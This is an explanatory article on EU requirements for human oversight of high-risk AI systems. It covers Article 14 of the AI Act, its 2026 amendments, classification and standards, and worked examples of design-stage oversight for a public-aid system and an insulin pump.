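# Human oversight of AI systems in EU guidance and law: duties at design, training and runtime, and the power to override

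## What is human oversight of AI, and which EU texts require it?

Human oversight of an AI system is monitoring by people who can judge how the system behaves and intervene to reduce risk. Examples include a clerk who checks a computer's recommendation before signing a decision and a nurse who can switch off a machine that doses a drug. In the European Union, the main legal source is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a class that covers listed sensitive uses and certain regulated products. Non-binding texts on oversight include ethics guidelines from 2019, technical standards that are mostly still drafts, and guides from the European Commission and national authorities.

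### Provider, deployer and overseer

In December 2025 the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, AESIA (2025), published 16 guides to the Act. They grew out of a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies try out AI systems under an authority's supervision. AESIA's examples include a system that predicts the risk of social exclusion and assesses access to public aid, and a smart insulin pump for managing chronic disease. The two need very different oversight, because a recommendation on an aid application can wait until someone reads it, but a pump that sets insulin doses acts on the patient's body within minutes, sometimes while the patient is asleep.

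Legal responsibility for such systems lies mainly with the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a software company sells the aid system to a regional social services department, the company is the provider and the department is the deployer. A department that commissions the software and runs it under its own name holds both roles. The overseer is the person the deployer assigns to oversee the system in use, such as a senior caseworker. An overseer is always a "natural person", the legal term for a human being rather than a company or public body.

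For the pump, the manufacturer is the provider, and a hospital that treats its patients with the device is the deployer. A diabetes nurse might be the overseer. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a patient who wears the pump at home has none of a deployer's duties, even though they may be the first to notice a wrong dose.

### The texts by legal force

The AI Act ranks highest. As an EU regulation, it binds providers and deployers directly, without the need for national legislation. *Article 14*, whose current wording appears in the European Commission's online AI Act Explorer, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, including by overriding or stopping them. The wording of Article 14 has not changed since 2024, but much around it changed in July 2026, when the European Parliament and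 Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

Harmonised standards are European technical standards that turn a legal requirement into specifications an engineer can build and test against. Providers don't have to follow them and may prove compliance some other way. But once a standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements the standard covers.

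The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They still carry weight, because national authorities will probably start from the Commission's reading. National guides such as Spain's are also non-binding, as Inside Privacy's *Spain Issues Guidance Under the EU AI Act* notes, and they rank lower because they come from one country's authority. They are useful because they are available before the harmonised standards. AESIA, the Spanish authority, offers its human oversight guide as practical advice for this interim period, but the 10 December 2025 edition predates the Digital Omnibus.

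The oldest text, the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, is voluntary and has no legal force. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of independent experts appointed by the Commission, published it in April 2019. The first of its seven requirements is "human agency and oversight", and it describes three models of oversight (human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command), which differ in when and how far people step in. The guidelines matter mostly as a precursor to the AI Act, whose recitals (the explanatory passages before its articles) refer back to them.

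### What makes a system high-risk

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so a provider first has to determine whether its system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two ways a system can qualify.

One way an AI system can be classed as high-risk is under Annex III of the Act, an exhaustive list of uses in eight areas, including biometrics, employment, migration and the courts. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider that markets a system for high-risk uses cannot avoid the classification by excluding those uses in its terms of service.

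The public-aid system is high-risk under point 5(a) of Annex III, which covers systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission counts minimum income, housing and unemployment benefits among these, but not tax remission, which it does not regard as a benefit or service as such. Either use is enough, so a system that only evaluates eligibility is high-risk even if it plays no part in the later decision to pay.

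The other route is for products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. It applies when the AI system is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment before sale. A component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is still a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide.

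The Commission's draft does not discuss insulin pumps, but under its tests a pump with automatic dosing fairly clearly meets both conditions. A large enough overdose of insulin can kill, even if the manufacturer markets automatic dosing as a convenience. EU medical device law also requires a notified body, which is an independent organisation, to assess devices that administer medicines before they reach the market.

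It is less certain how much of Article 14 will apply to the pump. The Digital Omnibus lets the Commission limit specific requirements of the Act, including oversight, for products whose own safety legislation already gives equivalent protection. Medical devices are eligible. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules, which must not lower the overall level of protection. The European Parliament and Council went further for machinery. Article 14 no longer applies to it directly, and the Commission must instead write matching requirements into the separate Machinery Regulation.

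### Does a human decision-maker take a system out of the class?

According to the European Commission, an AI system's classification depends on its intended purpose. Adding a person to the process does not change that purpose, so human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The provider of the aid system therefore cannot avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that its software only recommends and a caseworker decides. The law requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If that oversight also exempted them from the class, a provider could escape the duty to make it effective merely by promising that a person would be involved.

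In the draft's examples, a system that recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit is high-risk. So is a system that flags benefit claims for possible fraud, even though a human investigator takes over every flagged claim, because the flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal.

Human involvement has a limited role under Article 6(3), which the Commission calls the "filter". A provider may exempt a system that falls under Annex III by showing that it meets at least one of four conditions, for example that it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for an assessment. How people work with the system can help to prove that its task is that limited. Profiling, meaning automated evaluation of someone's personal circumstances or behaviour, rules out the exemption. A system that predicts a family's risk of social exclusion almost certainly profiles, so the provider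 in the aid example is unlikely to qualify for the exemption.

In the draft, the Commission distinguishes between two chatbots that assist a case handler, who remains responsible for the final decision in both situations. The first answers factual questions about an applicant, such as the applicant's age, and would pass the filter. The second gives legal answers tailored to the applicant's case and would be high-risk, because it has done more of the evaluation by the time the case handler decides.

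Some of the exemptions are more fragile. The Commission would also exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits, because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. That reasoning holds only if the handler opens the reports. In an office with a backlog, staff may read only the summary, and the exempted tool would then shape decisions without any of the Article 14 safeguards.

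All of this is still a draft. The European Commission published it on 19 May 2026, about three and a half months later than originally expected, and appears not to have adopted a final version by early December. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* that the Commission has promised a final text by the end of 2026, but the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte writes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that there is no formal timetable.

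The draft also covers only classification. The European Commission promised separate guidelines "in the future" on the requirements themselves, including what Article 14 requires in practice. Two months later, the Digital Omnibus kept those guidelines among the Commission's tasks but set no deadline for them. It did set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidance on how the Act fits together with existing product safety law.

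### When the duty begins to apply

Article 14 is binding law but does not yet apply, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the start dates for the high-risk rules shortly before the first of them was due to take effect.

| | Public-aid system (Annex III use) | Insulin pump (regulated product) |
|---|---|---|
| Original start date | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Start date now | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

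The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay mainly to the lateness of the standards and of the national authorities that are to enforce the rules. Published dates for the regulation itself vary. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service last updated in October 2026, gives the adoption date as 29 May 2026. The Official Journal, which is authoritative, records Parliament's position on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and the signing on 8 July. The regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

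If a provider placed a high-risk system on the market before the start date, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. For a product made in series, placing a single unit on the market before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same design. A manufacturer that lawfully sells one pump in July 2028 can therefore keep selling that model without meeting Article 14, provided the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design has changed. This deadline covers the aid system, which an authority could run for more than two and a half years after December 2027 before the oversight rules apply.

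Since February 2025, a related duty has required providers and deployers to attend to the AI literacy of staff who work with their systems, which would include overseers. The Digital Omnibus softened this duty as well. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Where the standards stand

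The Commission requests a harmonised standard, and two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, draft it in a joint committee called JTC 21, whose experts come from industry, academia and civil society. The Commission sends only observers. The Commission says it checks the published standard against the Act and, if satisfied, has the reference cited in the Official Journal. Only that citation creates the presumption of conformity, which means authorities must prove that a provider who followed the standard has broken the law.

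Harmonised standards are voluntary, but certain product laws let a manufacturer that has applied them skip the third-party assessment. When the product contains high-risk AI, the amended Act allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight.

In May 2023, the Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including human oversight. According to the European Parliament, CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management for providers of AI systems, came out in October 2026, while the others were still in development.

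The draft European standard (prEN) on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, lists it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), Part 3, published on 7 August 2026 and open to public comment until 7 October. Older documents, such as AESIA's, cite prEN 18229-1, which then covered logging, transparency and human oversight in a single draft.

The comment period ends just under 14 months before 2 December 2027. By that date, the committee has to work through the comments and settle a final text, and the Commission has to review it and have it cited. Given the two missed deadlines, this schedule could easily slip. The start dates in the amended Act do not depend on when the standards are ready, so the provider of an aid system may have to show that its oversight measures satisfy Article 14 without a cited standard to rely on.

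## At which stages does EU guidance want people to intervene?

EU guidance calls for human involvement when an AI system is designed, trained and used. None of the main passages on human oversight lists all three stages, so this division is drawn from several texts. The best-known definitions, from the ethics guidelines of April 2019, cover design and use but don't mention training.

### The three models of 2019

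*Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a European Commission policy paper, reproduces the three definitions by the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) in a footnote. The paper came out on the same day as the guidelines, and in it the Commission backed the group's seven requirements.

Human-in-the-loop means the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". A decision cycle is presumably one pass from input to output, such as processing one aid application or giving one insulin dose. The group added that such intervention is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". This is often true of the insulin pump, because a sleeping patient cannot approve a dose and waiting for approval could leave dangerously high blood sugar untreated.

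Under human-on-the-loop, people can intervene "during the design cycle of the system" and monitor its operation. Read literally, this definition lets them intervene in the design but only monitor the system once it is running.

Human-in-command, the broadest of the three, is the capability "to oversee the overall activity of the AI system", including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it in a given situation. The group's examples are a decision not to use the system at all, rules on how much discretion staff keep, and a guarantee that someone can override a decision. The override is therefore among the powers of whoever is in charge in these definitions, whereas under Article 14 it belongs to the overseer, who may be a much more junior employee.

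The expert group's guidelines define human-in-the-loop as a *capability* for intervention, and Pratesi and Siebert keep that wording in *Human Agency and Oversight*, a handbook entry adapted from the guidelines. The Commission's footnote changes the definition slightly, to the intervention itself. If caseworkers have a day to reopen any recommendation before it takes effect but hardly ever do so, they are in the loop under the group's wording but arguably not under the Commission's. No legal duty depends on this difference, but a department that buys a "human-in-the-loop" system should ask which of the two it is getting.

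Under the guidelines, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs, other things being equal. The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), a consultation version from that December, instead tied the need for more testing to greater system autonomy.

The change matters for systems that only make recommendations. The aid system has little autonomy because a caseworker decides, so under the draft rule it would need little extra testing. But if caseworkers cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones, they exercise little oversight, and under the final rule the system needs more testing, though the rule does not specify how much. Testing is an imperfect substitute for oversight, since a test before launch cannot cover an applicant whose circumstances nobody thought of.

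### Where training comes in

The European Commission's 2019 paper discusses training under data governance. The Commission wants developers to deal with biases and errors in a data set before they train on it. It also wants them to test and document their processes and data at each step, "such as planning, training, testing and deployment". People have to do this work, but the passage doesn't give anyone the power to halt or redirect the training.

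The 2018 draft comes closer to a three-stage rule. In its chapter on assessment, the AI HLEG called for evaluation at every step, from data gathering and initial design through development and training to use in practice. In the checklist that follows, it asked whether a process allows "human control, if needed, in each stage" and whether there is a stop button for systems that keep learning and for systems that make decisions on their own. Together, the list of steps and the question about control roughly give the division into design, training and runtime.

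That was a consultation draft, which the group then revised. According to the page for the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the draft drew more than 500 comments. Organisations tried out the revised checklist between June and December 2019, and in July 2020 the AI HLEG presented the final version, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, a self-assessment tool for developers and deployers. Pratesi and Siebert count 19 questions in it on human agency and oversight, some of which concern people's trust in AI systems and emotional attachment to them rather than control.

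Also in 2020, the Commission consulted on the law that became the AI Act, and it gave four examples of what human oversight could look like:

- An output takes no effect until a person has reviewed and validated it. The Commission's example was the refusal of social security benefits.
- An output takes effect at once, but a person can review it afterwards, as with a refused credit card application.
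- A person monitors the system and can deactivate it in real time, for instance with a stop button in a driverless car.
- Developers build in limits at the design phase, so that the car stops when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable.

Three of these apply at runtime and one at the design stage, so training is again missing. The Commission mentioned retraining elsewhere in the consultation, but as a remedy for systems that fail an official assessment because of their training data.

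Of the three stages, training is where the EU texts give the least support for human intervention. They say people should check the data and evaluate the result, but only a superseded draft includes a question about human control during training. Article 14 is narrower still, because the oversight it requires takes place only while the system is in use.

### Who steps in, and with what effect

In the public-aid system, interventions at different stages fall to different people and reach different numbers of applicants. A plausible arrangement looks like this:

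| Stage | Who intervenes | What they do | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Software company, with the department | Exclude some kinds of case from scoring; require a signature on every refusal | Limits every later recommendation |
| Training | The company's developers, with experienced caseworkers | Remove biased past decisions from the data; retrain after poor test results | Changes the pattern of recommendations |
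| Runtime, before the decision | Caseworker | Disregards or overrides a recommendation | Changes the outcome for one family |
| Runtime, after the decision | Reviewer in the department | Reverses a wrong refusal | The family gets its aid, but late |
| Runtime, whole system | Head of the department | Suspends use of the system | Staff process all applications by hand |

This system combines all three of the 2019 models. The caseworker is in the loop, the people who shape the design and monitor the results are on the loop, and the head of the department is in command. Describing the whole system with only one of these labels would therefore be misleading.

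Early interventions affect many applicants, but the people who make them know nothing about any individual applicant. Suppose the department used to refuse self-employed people because their income records were often incomplete. A system trained on those decisions would probably keep recommending refusal. A developer who notices the pattern can correct all future recommendations at once, while a caseworker sees one file at a time, and each refusal may look reasonable on its own. But only the caseworker can learn that an applicant lost a job yesterday.

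The timing of human review also matters. In the Commission's benefit example, a person reviews the refusal before it takes effect, whereas in its credit card example the refusal can take effect before any review. If the department handled emergency aid like a credit card application, a family could go without money for weeks before winning its review.

### Design time, runtime and inspection time

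Researchers have since proposed other ways to divide human involvement. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) use a cycle of design time, runtime and inspection time, when people review how the system has behaved. They define the provider's runtime as the period from first deployment until the system is retired, and the deployer's runtime as the time when the system is processing inputs. The deployer goes through its own cycle of design, runtime and inspection during the provider's runtime.

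In the aid example, the department might decide in April how high a risk score must be before an application gets priority. It might then process applications over the summer, study the refusals in September and adjust the threshold. For the department this is a full cycle, but for the software company all of it is runtime. An instruction that people must be able to intervene "at design time" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whose design time is meant.

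This scheme includes the review of past results, which the three-stage division leaves out, but it has no separate stage for training. Initial training is part of the provider's design work, which Baum and Laux mostly set aside, while retraining can follow from an inspection's findings. The older division is probably more useful to a provider, because choosing data and training a model are separate jobs with different mistakes to catch. A deployer such as the department may never train anything, so the cycle of setting up, using and reviewing is closer to its work.

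### A necessary link or an outside correction

Baum and Laux's main proposal is to distinguish the causal roles a person can have in a decision. They call a role constitutive if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution, and corrective if the process produces its output by default but the person can prevent, change or override it. They compare a person in the first role to a gate and a person in the second to a switch.

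A required signature is a gate, even when signing has become routine, because nothing happens without it, whereas a time limit for objections is a switch, because the output goes ahead if nobody objects. Baum and Laux regard this as a difference in kind, but an older scale of automation levels places the two arrangements on neighbouring steps, as if the second only gave the machine slightly more authority.

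Baum and Laux use "human-in-the-loop" for the constitutive role and "human-on-the-loop" for the corrective one, which doesn't match the 2019 guidelines. Caseworkers who have a day to reopen any recommendation can intervene in every decision cycle, so they are in the loop under the expert group's definition but on the loop under Baum and Laux's. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes the term's lack of a well-defined meaning as a recognised problem. A contract or compliance file would do better to state what happens when the person does nothing.

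Baum and Laux classify corrections by when they happen. A correction is synchronous if the person can act before the output takes effect, even if that means checking a batch of decisions at the end of the day. It is asynchronous if the person reviews logs afterwards and changes how the system will behave in future. An anticipatory correction sets limits in advance, which people can revise once they have seen the system at work; if nobody can revise the limits, they count as ordinary design.

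These distinctions suit the insulin pump better than the 2019 models do. Nobody is likely to correct a dose synchronously at three in the morning, but a doctor can set a maximum dose beforehand, and a nurse can review the week's readings and ask for a lower limit. A patient who is awake and feels unwell can also stop the pump. Overnight, the patient's safety depends mostly on the maximum dose, and therefore on how well the doctor chose it.

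Baum and Laux argue that human oversight is always corrective. On their account, a caseworker who has to sign every decision is part of the process, and signing does not make them its overseer. The Commission's 2019 paper, by contrast, lists human-in-the-loop among the ways to achieve oversight. Baum and Laux say they are not interpreting the AI Act's terms, so their account is not a reading of Article 14. It does expose a gap in compliance claims, because a signature proves that someone was involved but not that they could have noticed a mistake.

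### Does outside correction protect people better than a sign-off?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and lawyers widely read it as requiring a person in the decision chain. A caseworker who approves every decision without reading it can formally meet that requirement. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-implemented corrective role "may thus provide stronger protection" than the sign-off that Article 22 appears to require.

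They argue for this on conceptual grounds and do not test it. They also compare a corrective role that works well with a sign-off that works badly, and almost any safeguard would look better in such a comparison. A fairer comparison would give both arrangements the same staff and hours.

Suppose a caseworker has seven hours a day to review 200 recommendations, ten of which are wrong. Reviewing all of them leaves about two minutes for each. If such a quick look catches 20% of errors, the caseworker finds two. If the caseworker instead examines only 20 and lets the rest go out unchecked, each gets 21 minutes, and a careful look might catch 80% of the errors among them. This catches more errors than reviewing everything only if those 20 files contain more than a quarter of all the errors. A random selection of 20 would contain one error on average, so the caseworker would catch an average of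 0.8 errors, compared with two when reviewing everything.

The figures are invented, but the same condition holds for others: with equal staff time, outside correction works better than a sign-off only if the overseer is directed to the cases that are likely to be wrong. The system's confidence scores may not be enough for this, because a system trained on biased decisions can give high scores to wrong ones. Complaints from applicants would help, but they come too late for a synchronous correction, and the people most in need of aid may be the least likely to complain.

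Baum and Laux themselves accept that effective oversight may be more difficult for an overseer on the outside, who has to stay alert without being engaged in the decisions. They cite Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation", which describes how automation can leave people with a harder job and less practice at it. A corrective role can also be criticised as a formality. Green argued in 2022, as *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* summarises it, that human oversight policies in general fail to fix flawed government algorithms while lending them legitimacy.

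It also matters what happens when the person doesn't act. If a caseworker is ill, an application that needs their signature is delayed, whereas under a corrective arrangement the decision goes out unchecked. The delay is usually less harmful than an unchecked refusal of aid, because the case stays open, but more harmful than an unchecked approval. Delaying an insulin dose because a signature is missing could be dangerous.

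The claim therefore holds for the empty sign-off that Baum and Laux have in mind and for decisions too fast or too numerous for anyone to read, but not as a general rule. In the aid system, for example, a department has good reason to keep the signature, at least on refusals.

A department can also have both. But the caseworker who signs the decisions is often the only person available to oversee the system, and people are poor critics of a process they are part of. Baum and Laux suggest having a second, independent person review patterns across many decisions, and building the system to show when the caseworker's judgement departs from an independent benchmark. In the aid example, the second person could compare refusal rates for self-employed and salaried applicants each month, and would be more likely to find the fault in the training data than anyone who reads the files one by one.

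## What has to be decided at the design stage?

Much of what people can do to oversee a system at runtime depends on the provider's design choices. A reviewer can compare refusal rates for self-employed and salaried applicants only if the aid system stores each applicant's employment status, its own recommendation and the caseworker's decision. If the provider didn't design the system to store this data, the department cannot make up for it later by telling staff to be more careful.

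### What Article 14 asks of the provider

The first three paragraphs of Article 14 cover design-stage decisions. In the European Commission's consolidated text, paragraph 1 makes "appropriate human-machine interface tools" part of the provider's duty to design systems that people can oversee effectively.

Under paragraph 2, the aim of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when a system is used as intended and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. The focus is particularly on risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. A provider therefore can't use human oversight to excuse an inaccurate system.

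Under paragraph 3, the measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, but there is no formula for this. The same pump may need different measures on a hospital ward, where a nurse is awake all night, and in the home of a patient who lives alone.

The paragraph lets a provider build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Either way, the provider must identify the measures before it places the system on the market or puts it into service. A contract clause that makes the customer "responsible for human oversight" does not identify a measure, so it is hard to see how it could satisfy the paragraph.

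Article 14 prescribes a concrete procedure only for remote biometric identification systems. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Those responsible for other systems have to work out their own measures.

### Which decisions come first

*Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021) gives a more detailed order of work, dividing development into six phases: objectives, requirements, high-level design, data collection and preparation, detailed design and development, and testing. Dainow and Brey wrote it for researchers applying to Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. It is not official EU guidance, and applicants do not have to follow it.

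Most oversight features belong in the third phase, when the team settles the system's overall architecture. At that point the team should plan how people will override the system's decisions, how the system will record its decisions for later review, and how outsiders can audit it. Dainow and Brey point out that this may require functions that report internal activity but contribute nothing to the system's main task. A team short of money will be tempted to cut those functions, because the product works without them.

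Some decisions made before the architecture is designed can make oversight difficult. At the objectives phase, the team should consider whether the system's aims leave enough room for oversight. At the requirements phase, the team chooses its techniques, and some deep learning methods may be a poor choice where people need to understand the output. Dainow and Brey contrast a system that approves personal loans, which must be able to explain every decision in readable form, with one that manages appointments, which need not explain as much. The aid system is much closer to the loan system.

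They also want developers, where possible, to be able to restore any earlier state of the system and check what it would have done then. Suppose a family appeals in November against a refusal from March, and the company updated the model in June. Without the March version and the March data, nobody can reproduce the recommendation, so the department has to defend a decision it can no longer explain.

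### From a risk to a scenario

The draft standard prEN 18229-3 should eventually give providers a method. DIN has made only the table of contents public, which does not show what the clauses require. Its headings cover identifying risk scenarios, the reaction timeframe, and selecting and documenting measures, in that order. The order makes sense because a designer has to know what a measure must prevent, and how quickly, before choosing it.

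The scenarios should come from the risk management that Article 9 of the Act requires. The provider has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, judge how serious they are, and take measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. AESIA wants providers to do this for both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and to make it part of the system's governance.

A risk described only as "wrong dose" is too vague to design against. AESIA describes a usable scenario, in which a physical fault in the pump distorts the blood readings, the system proposes an unsuitable dose, no doctor checks it, and the patient injects it. Each step suggests a different measure. A second sensor could expose the fault, a dose limit could block the proposal, and a doctor or the patient could refuse the dose.

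A comparable scenario for the aid system might begin with a self-employed applicant whose income records are incomplete. The system recommends refusal, a tired caseworker confirms it, and the applicant's family can't pay the rent. Foreseeable misuse of the aid system would include approving recommendations in batches to clear a backlog. For the pump, it would include a patient silencing the alarm at night because it keeps going off.

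### How long does a person have?

Once the scenario is clear, the designer can compare the time until harm occurs with the time needed to prevent it. The time needed is how long a person takes to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, plus how long the remedy takes to work. Live intervention can prevent the harm only if this total is shorter than the time until harm occurs.

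The illustration below applies this to an automatic dosing pump, where a faulty sensor causes an overdose, and to a system that switches power lines within milliseconds. All the figures are assumptions chosen to show the method, not medical or engineering advice.

| | Pump, patient awake | Pump, patient asleep | Power-line switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 5 min | 30 min | 0.3 s |
| Understand | 5 min | 10 min | 2 s |
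| Decide | 3 min | 3 min | 1 s |
| Act | 2 min | 2 min | 0.6 s |
| Remedy takes effect | 15 min | 15 min | 0.1 s |
| **Total** | **30 min** | **60 min** | **4 s** |
| **Time to harm** | **50 min** | **50 min** | **0.2 s** |

The patient who is awake has 20 minutes to spare, while the sleeping patient is ten minutes too late. The manufacturer could shorten the time to notice, for example by having the alarm also ring a relative's phone. It could instead lengthen the time to harm by capping the hourly dose, so that the same fault takes two hours to become dangerous. The cap is more reliable because it works even when nobody hears the alarm. The pump could also suspend dosing automatically when its readings become implausible, though an unnecessary suspension risks high blood sugar.

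In the third case, the harm happens before anyone can notice the problem, so no interface can help a person prevent it. People can still set limits in advance, install an automatic cut-off and study the records afterwards. prEN 18229-3 evidently covers such systems, since DIN lists a clause on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", but the clause's content is not public.

The words "when technically feasible" in Article 14(3) qualify the measures that a provider builds into the system, but they do not remove the duty in Article 14(1) to make effective oversight possible. A provider that proves live intervention impossible probably still has to show that its other measures are enough. If they are not, the system has too much autonomy for that use.

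A designer should also base these estimates on a bad night rather than an average one. Suppose one nurse covers 40 patients and each pump raises three alarms in an eight-hour shift. That is 120 alarms, or one every four minutes. If each takes five minutes to deal with, the nurse has ten hours of work to do in eight, and the queue grows until the estimate in the table's "notice" row is wrong for every patient.

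### How many cases can people check?

The draft standard sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Retrospective review of outputs comes too late to protect the first person harmed. Alerts help only if the system can detect that something is wrong, and it may not when a faulty sensor produces believable readings. Continuous monitoring avoids both problems, but it requires a person's full attention even though usually nothing happens.

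AESIA usually recommends human approval of each output of a high-risk system before it takes effect, even when the number of decisions is high. This arrangement has no heading of its own among these three. AESIA advises against relying on correction afterwards, because damage to someone's fundamental rights may be difficult to reverse.

In AESIA's version of the pump example, the system proposes the next dose and a doctor validates or adjusts it before the patient fills the pump and administers the insulin. This works if doses are infrequent, but it changes the product, since the pump no longer acts on its own. A pump that recalculates every five minutes would generate 288 proposals a day for each patient. Reviewing them at one minute each would take a doctor 4.8 hours. A manufacturer of such a pump can't follow the recommendation literally and would have to rely on dose limits, alarms and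 later review.

High volume causes the same difficulty in an office. As a second illustration, again with assumed figures, take a system that produces 10,000 recommendations a day, each of which needs three minutes of human review:

- 10,000 cases × 3 minutes = 30,000 minutes, or 500 hours
- 500 hours ÷ 7 working hours per reviewer = 71.4, so 72 reviewers

This assumes that nobody is ill, on leave or in a meeting. If 15% of staff are absent on a typical day, the department needs 85. If it hires only 20 people and still requires them to check every case, they have about 50 seconds for each one. The department could instead review only refusals, which would take 15 reviewers if refusals make up a fifth of cases, or a random 10% sample, which would take eight.

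Cheaper designs, in which people review only some cases, leave some errors undiscovered, and the choice of cases determines which ones. A department that reviews only refusals will miss families who receive too little aid, because their applications count as approved. The designer should do this calculation before anyone promises that a person will review every case, since that promise determines the staffing, the interface and how fast the system may issue decisions.

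In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) describe four workshops in which people from psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers. This was too little time, at less than 15 seconds per answer, but many participants tried to check every one anyway, partly from a sense of responsibility, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

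### What the interface should show

The participants then designed interfaces on paper. They wanted to sort answers by the AI's confidence and to find students just below the pass mark, for whom one wrongly marked answer could decide the result. One participant suggested showing the AI's grading policy instead of individual results, so that an overseer could find faults in the policy. Faas and colleagues derived twelve design considerations from these sessions and from research on job design. These include a manageable workload and a clear division of tasks between the person and the AI.

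Some participants left out any way to correct a grade directly, because having one tempted them to go back to grading everything themselves. One group preferred to send doubtful answers back to the AI for a new evaluation. This is a poor model for a high-risk system, though it may suit an overseer's working day, because Article 14 expects the overseer to be able to override an output. A designer could put the override on a separate screen, so that it is available without tempting the overseer to redo every case. The workshops were small and nobody tested whether the paper designs helped people find more errors, so the results are better evidence of what overseers find tiring than of what makes them accurate.

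AESIA starts from the different people who need information. For the aid system, it lists three groups:

- The officials who grant aid should see whether awards follow the aid policy, how often predictions of social exclusion come true, and whether similar families receive similar results.
- The technicians who monitor the system need the same information in technical form.
- Applicants should learn why they were refused or received a certain amount, and what would have to be different for them to qualify.

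The second item for the officials is harder to provide than it looks, because if a family receives aid and avoids social exclusion, the prediction may have been wrong or the aid may have worked. During design, the provider has to decide what counts as a correct prediction and how long the department must follow a family to find out. Otherwise the screen may show a precise accuracy figure that means very little.

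AESIA also wants the system to record both what it proposed or did and what the responsible person finally did. A department can use this record to calculate how often caseworkers disagree with the system and on what kinds of application. Another feature is a "forced error" mode, which produces deliberate mistakes in a test environment to see whether people catch them. The provider has to build this mode, even though the deployer will use it to train staff.

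### What a provider can leave to the deployer

Article 14 does not rank built-in measures above those left to the deployer. Article 9 comes closer, requiring providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, to control those that remain, and to give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A pump manufacturer that could build in a dose limit would therefore struggle to justify using the manual to tell nurses to watch for excessive doses instead.

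Some measures can only come from the deployer. The software company can require a caseworker's signature before a refusal goes out, but it can't hire the caseworkers. It can, however, state the conditions under which its design works, for example that one person should review no more than 140 cases in a seven-hour day, at three minutes each. A department with too few staff to meet that limit then knows before buying the system that it would be operating outside those conditions.

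The draft standard's section on measures that deployers implement includes a clause that DIN lists as "Limitations on residual risk". Residual risk is the risk that remains after other measures. The heading suggests that the committee wants some limit on the risk that providers can pass on to deployers, but the table of contents doesn't show where that limit is.

AESIA gives deployers a larger role in design than Article 14 does. It says the deployer sets the requirements, decides how much autonomy the system gets and checks the result in acceptance tests, while the provider builds the technical means. This division suits a pump less well than it suits a regional department that commissions its own aid system. The pump's manufacturer sells one design to hundreds of hospitals and has to settle most of the safeguards before it knows which hospitals will buy it. For such a product, the provider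 would do better to define which levels of autonomy are safe under which conditions and let each hospital choose among them.

### What the provider has to write down

The provider must record these decisions in two sets of documents. The instructions for use, required by Article 13, are for the deployer and must describe the system's capabilities and limitations and the human oversight measures, including the technical aids for interpreting outputs. Authorities and notified bodies use the technical documentation, required by Article 11, to assess whether the system complies. This documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs, and small companies may provide it in simplified form.

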